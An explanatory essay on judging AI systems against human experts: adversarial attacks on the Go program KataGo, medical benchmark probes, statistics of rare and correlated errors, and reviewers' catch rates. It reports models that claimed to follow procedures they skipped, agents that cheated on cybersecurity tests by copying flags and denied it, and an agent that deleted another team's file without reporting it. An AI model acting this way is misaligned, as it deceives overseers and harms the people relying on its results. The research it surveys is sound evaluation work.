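Adversarial probing means choosing inputs to make a system fail or reveal a difference, as when a golf club deliberately gives its AI system a faulty booking file. The tester tries many inputs, keeps the ones that cause trouble and varies them to find worse ones. GDPval's graders couldn't choose inputs because they judged work on a fixed set of typical tasks. Turing's interrogator could ask anything but might not know where the weaknesses were. The psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY didn't even know that one patient was a program.

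A good result on typical tasks is weak evidence of what such a search would find, because unusual inputs barely affect an average. Suppose the AI's manuals are just like the concierge's unless two steps in the booking file contradict each other, which happens in one file in 1,000. In those cases, the AI always copies out both steps, while the concierge always corrects them. For a randomly chosen file, the total variation distance is only 0.001, so the best possible judge would name the source correctly 50.05% of the time. A judge who could supply a contradictory file would be right every time.

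Free questioning only helps if the questioner happens to think of contradictions. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program just to beat it. This attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, and it learned only from its own moves.

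The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon, which worked only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the search against the protected version and found a much deeper flaw in how KataGo judges large groups of stones that form a ring.

The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. Finding this attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

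The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, but it wins against KataGo by exploiting one weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

Professionals and enthusiasts had by then used KataGo for about three years as an opponent and to analyze games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw. A panel of professionals comparing KataGo's ordinary games with a champion's would probably have preferred KataGo's. They would have been right about those games, but the comparison wouldn't have exposed the flaw.

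### Repairs that didn't last

In December 2022, KataGo's training began including some positions with rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against an updated version that looked ahead only modestly. After the attacker trained more against such versions, it won 47% of 400 games, even with KataGo looking much further ahead.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had continued into 2024. The second alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's network, which analyzes the board by combining small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The team trained new attackers against each repaired program. The table shows the results when the programs examined 65,536 positions per move.

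| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

These attackers all used variants of the ring. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often lost to the next. Another attacker found an unrelated trick and won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version, although it did worse when KataGo looked further ahead.

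Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report better results from a network that mixes the two designs. The network lowered what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had already published, and did not train a new attacker. Since Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, the 24% is weak evidence of how the network would perform against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

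In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of these positions correctly but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many rare combinations to cover with examples.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually fragile. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a language model trained on human writing will have different weaknesses. But Tseng and colleagues see Go as one of the easier cases to defend, because the program is far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves.

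### Medical questions with something missing

Testers can also find weaknesses by hand. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test for AI, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the least, from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell the most, from 81% to 43%.

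Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that really reasons should score the same. A doctor who isn't sure can answer the original questions by picking the most plausible option, but on the altered ones has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, including perhaps a test that some colleagues would order anyway. Doctors would probably lose marks too, but none took the test. The differences between models are more informative, because all six faced the same harder questions.

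In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) instead removed the images from medical journal questions that pair a short case description with an image such as a scan. GPT-5 scored 81% with the images and 68% without them on questions from one journal, and 87% and 83% on questions from another. A high score on the second set is therefore poor evidence that a model can read scans.

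The team then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. The answer options seem to have contained clues. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3% without images because it often refused to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing.

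For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score dropped from 83% to 52%. They take this as a sign that models associate pictures with answers without properly interpreting them, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had ignored them and repeated its earlier answers, it would have scored at most 17%, because every answer that had been correct would now be wrong.

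A grader who saw only GPT-5's correct answers to the original questions couldn't tell which depended on the image. Whether an answer depends on the image matters for a patient whose scan shows something unusual for their symptoms.

### Right once and right every time

Those medical studies tested models that are now well out of date. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple everyday questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

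*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam of 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to be surprising.

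The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a family as correct only if the model answers every variant correctly on every attempt. On this measure the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right many times in a row. With four attempts at each of a family's four variants, it needs 16 correct answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with randomly scattered mistakes, would manage that in only 61% of families. The five best models did much better, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of families. If 3% of all answers were wrong and all of them fell in 14% of the families, the models still got about four in five answers right in those families, and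 a tester who tried one of them once would usually see a correct answer.

All five top models got each variant right at least once in four attempts, so they could solve every question, but not reliably. About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that these included misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

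The team chose the original questions because they had caused failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The team based that choice on models available in May and June 2026, so the questions may also miss weaknesses that first appear in later models.

### People fall for tricks too

An AI system's failures on trick inputs show that it differs from an expert only if the expert would have handled the same inputs correctly. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 common-sense and trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its makers have since crossed out a claim on the site that people beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. Wu says that looped groups of stones also confuse human Go players at first.

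The Go studies compared programs with people. Amateurs beat the attacker that beat KataGo, and one of Tseng and colleagues' standards was that a program shouldn't make losing blunders that a human would avoid. None of the repaired programs met that standard. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can do, but being able to do a task is a lower standard than getting every variant right on every attempt. Someone who has counted mugs in a dozen pictures will eventually miscount. A fair comparison would score people by families of variants too.

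It is harder to search for human and AI weaknesses with equal effort. The Go attacker could practice against an unchanging opponent for as long as its makers could pay for the computing. Nobody can practice on a human professional that way, and a professional who lost to a ring would start watching for rings. This makes the contest unfair as a test of skill, but the same asymmetry exists when people use these systems. Anyone who can run a copy of an AI system can practice on it in private, and an attack that works on that copy will usually work on every other copy until the developer changes the system.

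### Failures that nobody would trigger

Most users will never encounter the inputs that a determined search finds. Wu describes ring positions as very rare in KataGo's training games, so someone using the program to review an ordinary game has little reason to worry about them. A golf club might likewise accept a system that mishandles one booking file in 1,000, if the mistakes are easy to fix.

The calculation changes when users gain from a failure. Suppose the club lets the system approve bookings, and an odd form of request gets a member a free night. Members might hit on it by accident once in 100,000 requests, but a member who discovers it will use it every time and may tell friends. The average over past requests then doesn't predict future losses. Students whose essays are marked by an automated system, and customers whose claims are handled by one, have similar reasons to look for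 weaknesses.

They might not even need access to the system they want to fool. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of its games against a different program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but people who had learned the method later beat both programs and several others.

Some probes also use inputs that honest users would send. A manager might well reword a request or move a table to another page, and Humanity's First Exam uses similar variations.

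### When a search finds nothing

One failure proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds none may have missed it. In three of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the attacker did relatively badly, which made those versions of KataGo look safer. The attacker from the last round then beat all three versions. The team concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck on poor strategies and that the three versions were no more robust than the final one.

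The last-round attacker won 42% of games against the final version even when the final version examined 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help. Anyone who had tested only with the separately trained attacker might have concluded that looking further ahead solved the problem.

Testers who find nothing should therefore report how hard they looked, including their access, number of attempts and computing used. Tseng and colleagues treat the computing needed to train a winning attacker as one measure of a program's robustness. Even a successful search gives only an upper limit on that amount, because somebody else may find an attack that needs less.

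## Rare errors and errors that raters cannot see

Suppose an AI system writes booking manuals exactly as the concierges do, except that one in 100 includes the code that opens every member's front door. Ordinary use will produce this fault sooner or later without anyone searching for it, but a blind comparison could still miss it. The AI's manuals differ from the concierges' in only 1% of cases, so by the best-judge formula even a perfect judge shown one manual at a time would name the source correctly only 50.5% of the time.

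Counting correct guesses is an impractical way to detect an edge of half a percentage point. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 620 judgments, and a gap one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many, or about 62,000. Someone who looks for door codes instead has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 of the AI's manuals, since the chance that none has one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Searching takes so much less work because 99% of the AI's manuals are no different from the concierges', and guesses about those add only noise. But it works only if the reader can recognize a disastrous error.

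### The rule of three

When reviewers check *n* outputs and find no disasters, the true rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the highest rate that would still give a clean result one time in 20 satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

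By the statistical rule of three, a model that completed GDPval's 220 human-graded tasks without a disaster could still have a true disaster rate as high as 1.4%, or about one output in 73. GDPval's three attempts per task give 660 outputs, which would lower this upper limit to 0.45% if they were independent. But a task that causes a disaster once is likely to cause one again, so the real limit is between the two.

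To show that a system causes fewer than one disaster in 10,000 manuals, a golf club would need 30,000 reviews that find no disaster. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average to assess an output, at a cost of $86. At those rates, the reviews would take one person 27 years of full-time work and cost about $2.6 million. A single disaster would raise the number of reviews needed to about 47,000. A system that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 reviews without a disaster. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true disaster rate of about one in 134,000.

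The club has probably never checked 30,000 of its concierges' manuals either. If concierges print a door code once in 1,000 manuals, it would be strange to reject an AI system for doing so once in 5,000. The club needs to know whether the AI does worse than its staff, which also takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI's rate is double the concierges' one in 1,000, the club would need about 18,500 manuals from the AI and as many from the concierges.

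### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a million queries would happen 1,000 times a day. People answering the same queries would also fail sometimes, so the fair way to compare them with a model is by failures per query.

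The paper proposes a way to extrapolate from small tests using the probability that each query will trigger the failure, rather than whether it did so on one try. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and the paper finds that the risk of the worst queries grows as a power law with the number of queries.

In a simplified version, suppose that the AI prints a door code in one run out of 1,000 on the riskiest of 100 booking files, and in one run out of 100 on the riskiest of 1,000 files. A tester who ran each file once would probably see no door codes. But if the worst file's risk keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in files, the AI should print a door code in about one run out of ten on the riskiest of 10,000. The paper extrapolates in the same way from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment of 100,000.

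The forecasts depend on which queries are in the test, and luck also affects what happens in deployment. A forecast from ordinary booking files would be little help if the dangerous files were of a kind that the test left out. Still, researchers can't make forecasts like this for people, because a concierge can't write the same manual 1,000 times without remembering the earlier attempts. Researchers may therefore know more about an AI system's rare errors than about an expert's.

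### A few errors can do most of the harm

Rare errors matter when they are much worse than common ones. Suppose the club reviews 1,000 manuals from each source and scores every minor error as one point of harm:

| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Harm if a serious error counts 24 times as much | Harm if it counts 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concierges | 100 | 1 | 124 | 1,100 |
| AI | 50 | 2 | 98 | 2,050 |

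Graders would probably favor the AI, whose manuals contain about half as many errors. They would be right if serious errors had a weight of 24, but above a weight of 50 the AI does more harm. At a weight of 1,000 it does nearly twice as much, and two manuals account for 98% of its total. A test of 220 manuals from each source would often include no serious errors.

The weight of 24 comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a study of medical advice that weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. The researchers tried many sets of weights and chose one where small changes to the weights barely affected the ranking of AI systems. That is sensible for a ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital deciding whether to use a system needs weights that reflect how much each kind of error harms patients.

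### GDPval's severity audit

Patwardhan and colleagues checked how bad some of GPT-5's failures were by asking other experts in the same occupations to rate the outputs that had lost to the human expert's version.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing outputs | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but worse than the human's | about 48% |
| Better than the human's after all | 23% |
| Bad and not fit for use | about 26% |
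| Catastrophic if used | about 3% |

"Catastrophic" outputs were harmful or dangerously wrong, such as those that insulted a customer, gave the wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, so 3% of its losses is about 1.8% of everything it submitted.

The true figure could be higher, because the team audited only the losing outputs. A grader who preferred GPT-5's manual for its clear instructions might have missed the door code on page nine. The figure could also be lower. The second group of experts often disagreed with the first about which version was better, and when catastrophic errors are rare, even a few false alarms inflate the rate a lot. If the second group wrongly called one harmless output in 100 catastrophic, about a third of the 3% would be false alarms.

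The audit also left out the human experts' work. Experts insult customers and give wrong diagnoses too, so nobody can tell from these results whether 1.8% is worse than their rate.

Even a rate this low can cancel almost all of the savings from using AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's work on one task costs $361 in wages. If a club used every output unchecked, 1.8% of outputs were catastrophic, and each catastrophe cost $20,000, the expected loss would be $360 per task. They acknowledge that their cost comparison leaves out catastrophic mistakes. GPT-5 is an old model by now and newer ones may make far fewer of these mistakes, but a higher win rate isn't enough to show that they do.

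### Equal ratings and unequal errors

When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues (2024) compared physicians' summaries of 100 hospital stays with summaries GPT-4 Turbo wrote for the same stays. Twenty-two physicians rated both versions without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them also checked the summaries for errors against all the notes from each stay.

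| | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| – Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| – Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| – Invented details | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Neither the quality ratings nor reviewers' preferences differed significantly. Yet the AI's summaries had 60% more errors, and reviewers judged their overall potential for harm to be more than twice as high, though low in both cases. The average error was about equally harmful whoever made it, so the greater potential for harm came from the number of errors. Reviewers also found the AI's summaries more concise and coherent but less complete, which probably explains why the quality ratings were similar.

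The AI's average of nearly three errors per summary would sound unacceptable without the comparison to physicians, who averaged almost two. Physicians also included unsupported details about as often as the AI, although Williams and colleagues note that some may have been facts the physician knew but nobody had written down.

The study was too small to compare the worst errors. The AI made six that could have caused permanent harm and the physicians made five. With 100 summaries from each, counts this close could easily occur even if one source made such errors twice as often as the other.

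A larger Dutch study found a difference among the worst summaries that the overall scores didn't show. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had eight clinicians rate 292 pairs of summaries, two to each pair. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both sources. But when asked whether they would trust each summary for routine use, both raters said no to nine of the AI's summaries and to none of the physicians'. If the two sources were equally likely to fail, the chance of all nine coming from the same source would be about 0.004. Some raters may have distrusted the AI's summaries because they recognized its style, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge. But 20 of the AI's summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness, and half of those left out the course of the illness.

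The Dutch raters reported no invented details in any AI summary. By the rule of three, this would limit the rate to about 1%, but the raters couldn't see the patients' full records, so they couldn't distinguish a plausible invented detail from a real one. Williams and colleagues' reviewers had the notes and found 0.23 invented details per AI summary, a rate that would have produced about 67 in the Dutch set. The Dutch hospital used a different model, and its summaries may have contained fewer invented details, but the raters couldn't confirm that without the records.

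### Omissions

Omissions are especially hard to notice because the answer contains nothing to object to. To catch them, Wu and colleagues had specialists decide in advance what a good answer should include. They adapted 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. An AI's answer then lost marks for recommending something harmful or leaving out something important. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating.

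Across 20 language models and four specialized medical tools, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an error with the potential for severe harm. More than 80% of those errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models, using another language model to score the answers. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm from omissions and 0.09 for harm from its recommendations.

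These rates need a baseline too. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of Wu and colleagues' cases, a higher rate than any model's. The team also had 101 generalist physicians answer some of the cases. The physicians scored higher with AI help than without it, but even with help they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. A hospital that rejected those systems because of their omissions might be relying on doctors who leave out more than the systems do.

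Some of the omissions may also be less serious than they sound. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the gaps were in counseling and follow-up, which a generalist might not consider part of the question.

Even a benchmark built to find severe errors can miss rare ones. Wu and colleagues tested 11 versions of each case, 1,100 in total, but a system that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. Given the correlations they report, the 1,100 versions carry about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases. By the rule of three, a system that made no severe errors on the benchmark could still make them in about 2% of cases.

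### Planted errors that experts missed

Planting errors as positive controls also shows what share of mistakes reviewers catch. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 educational videos, then showed them an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they analyzed the 26 changes they judged valid tests. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

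The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. These errors were easier to catch than many real ones, since the team had kept only those that raters could check by watching the video.

The raters did worse on a real error that took knowledge of biology to spot. One video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division, and without AI help all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI system caught the mistake.

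The rule of three gives a weaker limit when reviewers miss some disasters. If they notice a share *s* of disasters, a clean result on *n* tasks limits only the rate of disasters they would notice, so the limit on the true rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*). With a catch rate of 44%, the limit after 220 clean tasks would be 3.1% instead of 1.4%. False alarms also add work. If three of 300 manuals contained door codes, reviewers this accurate would flag about one of the three along with 30 harmless manuals, and someone would have to check every flagged manual.

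The catch rate for AI-written work could be higher or lower than 44%. Dong and colleagues tested judgments of videos, a subjective task on which the raters often disagreed with each other. A single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided the correct scores. Anyone who relies on a review that found no errors should measure their own reviewers' catch rate, using the kinds of errors they are worried about.

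### The right output by the wrong route

Some failures are not visible in the finished work. For example, the writer of a manual might claim to have confirmed the deposit with the accounts office, and the sentence would read the same whether or not anyone had checked.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether AI systems followed instructions about how to do a task. In one experiment, Shin told six models to check 50 files by opening each one individually. Under the default wording, no model complied in any of the 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then processed the files in a batch. Compliance was often higher on other tasks. It was 97% when models were told to record a reason for each decision, but 4% when they were told to mask personal data before analyzing it.

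The default result is less serious than it looks because the models are now old, and bluntly telling them not to read the files in a batch raised compliance to at least 90% for four of the six. In another experiment, a single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 default cases. But someone has to notice the problem before correcting it, and nine non-experts who saw only the text of the sessions failed, by majority vote, to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied.

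Shin goes too far in arguing from information theory that no reader, human or machine, could ever reliably detect the failure from text alone. The theorem shows that a reader can't extract information that the text lacks, but a model that skims 50 files may well write a vaguer report than one that reads them. Language models judging the same sessions were right up to 60% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, so the text probably contained some clues. The argument holds when the text would be the same whether or not the failure occurred, as with the deposit.

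People also skip procedures they claim to follow. Shin cites audits of surgical checklists that found a gap of 96.5 percentage points between stated and actual compliance, only slightly smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's 100-point gap.

Cheating is the extreme case, because the cheater's answer can be identical to an honest one. In many cybersecurity tests, the answer is a hidden string of characters called a flag, and a copied flag is the same as one obtained by breaking into the system. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 such tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they cheated by means such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. A client whose system has no published solution would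 get the lower success rate. Even with the strictest warning against cheating, models cheated in 8.5% of attempts.

Asking the model may not reveal errors that raters miss. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

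The newest results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which the AI security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Someone who checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

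A low cheating rate in 25 scenarios doesn't rule out cheating in others, and the tracker ranks models against each other, not against people. Employees also cut corners, and a fair comparison would require giving them the same tasks and monitoring them as closely as the models. That would be harder to arrange, because much of a concierge's day isn't recorded the way software can log an agent's every action.

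Logs help only if someone examines them carefully. Two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis reports cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Some of the difference may come from newer models or different tasks, but an auditor who skims the logs can also miss cheating, just as a grader can miss a door code.

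## Errors shared across many cases

An error rate doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose a new illness reaches a country each year and 1,000 people catch it. Each patient sees a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 5% chance of misdiagnosing it. About 50 patients a year get the wrong diagnosis.

Now suppose 1,000 copies of one good doctor replace them. This doctor also gets 5% of new illnesses wrong, but the copies know the same things and reason in the same way, so they are all right or all wrong. In 19 years out of 20, on average, every patient gets the right diagnosis, and in the other year all 1,000 get the wrong one. The long-run average is still 50 wrong diagnoses a year.

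A panel that judged one randomly chosen diagnosis at a time could never detect the replacement. It would find 5% of diagnoses wrong in either case, and the total variation distance between the two sources would be zero. Pairs of diagnoses from the same year are more informative, because two different doctors disagree 9.5% of the time, with one right and the other wrong, while two copies never disagree. A judge who saw all 1,000 diagnoses from one year could almost always tell which source produced them, since the doctors would make around 50 errors and the copies either none or 1,000.

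### Second opinions and bad years

The copies make second opinions worthless. If three independent doctors vote, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Three copies are wrong 5% of the time, the same as one.

The number of errors also varies much more from year to year. If each of *n* decisions has a chance *p* of being wrong, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

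√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation between errors | Majority of three is wrong | Standard deviation of errors in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 69 |
| 0.4 | 2.4% | 138 |
| 1 (copies) | 5% | 218 |

The middle column assumes that the three reviewers make the same judgment in a share ρ of cases and judge independently in the rest. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few studies could detect, more than triples the variation in the last column.

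These figures apply when the cases are alike. If the 1,000 patients had 1,000 unrelated illnesses, the copies' errors would be scattered too, and the standard deviation would be about 7 again. If each wrong diagnosis does the same damage regardless of what happens to other patients, 50 a year do as much harm in total as 1,000 once every 20 years. But a health service that can cope with 50 badly treated patients may not cope with 1,000 at once.

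### How often models make the same mistakes

If employers used models from several developers, the models' errors might be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 harder ones. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On the first set, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

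*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure of similarity works like Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement calculated from the two models' accuracy. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

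Better models can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3, are both wrong in 8.8% of cases. If their error rates fell to 5% and the correlation doubled, they would both be wrong in only 3.1%. But the second model would catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

AI judges on a panel also tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges provide about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

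Adding different models to a panel helps only if they are accurate enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between two versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker one that anyone can download was 0.07. But a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok scored 0.933 on a test of choosing the better answer, while a larger panel that included the weaker models scored 0.915.

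Correlations between pairs of reviewers also don't determine how often all of them are wrong at once. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong in 5% of cases, and each pair is wrong together in 1%. If those are the same cases for every pair, all three reviewers, and therefore the majority, are wrong in 1% of cases. If they are different cases for each pair, the three are never all wrong, but the majority is wrong in 3% of cases.

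Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the problems that every model got wrong. All 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%, about twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No system that chooses among those models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could score above 94.8% on these problems. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be errors in the answer key or the marking program, since the pool included some of the strongest models of mid-2026.

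Models can share errors that a faulty answer key doesn't explain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 between different small models' errors in estimating quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the shared error by only about 5%. The models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates wouldn't cancel the errors.

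### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Two students who both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia probably didn't copy from each other, because Sydney is the tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats all wrong options as equally tempting, which makes the models look more alike than they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline, which estimates from the other models how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway.

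Question difficulty causes a similar problem, since models that fail on the same hard questions will have correlated errors even if they have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed Kim and colleagues' data with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

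But Jo and colleagues estimated how hard each question was from the AI models' own failures. When they included only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them missed counted as hard, and the models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. Their data can't show whether the models share blind spots or the questions are just hard.

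Anyone deciding whether to replace experts can partly avoid this dispute by checking whether the experts miss the same cases as the models. If they do, the replacement changes little, but if they miss different cases, patients lose the benefit of a second opinion, whatever the reason for the models' shared failures.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) contains the most direct comparison. Two dermatologists and two AI models judged whether the skin growths in 656 photographs were cancerous, and biopsies established the correct answers. The two dermatologists were wrong on the same images more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. So were the two models, though their errors overlapped less than the dermatologists' did. On images that both dermatologists got right, the models'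 errors overlapped about as much as chance predicts, which suggests that most of the models' overlap came from cases that were also hard for people.

However, the models' shared errors varied with skin tone. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The overlap between the dermatologists' errors didn't vary significantly with skin tone. Two dermatologists can't represent the profession, and the models are now old, but few other studies have measured experts' shared errors.

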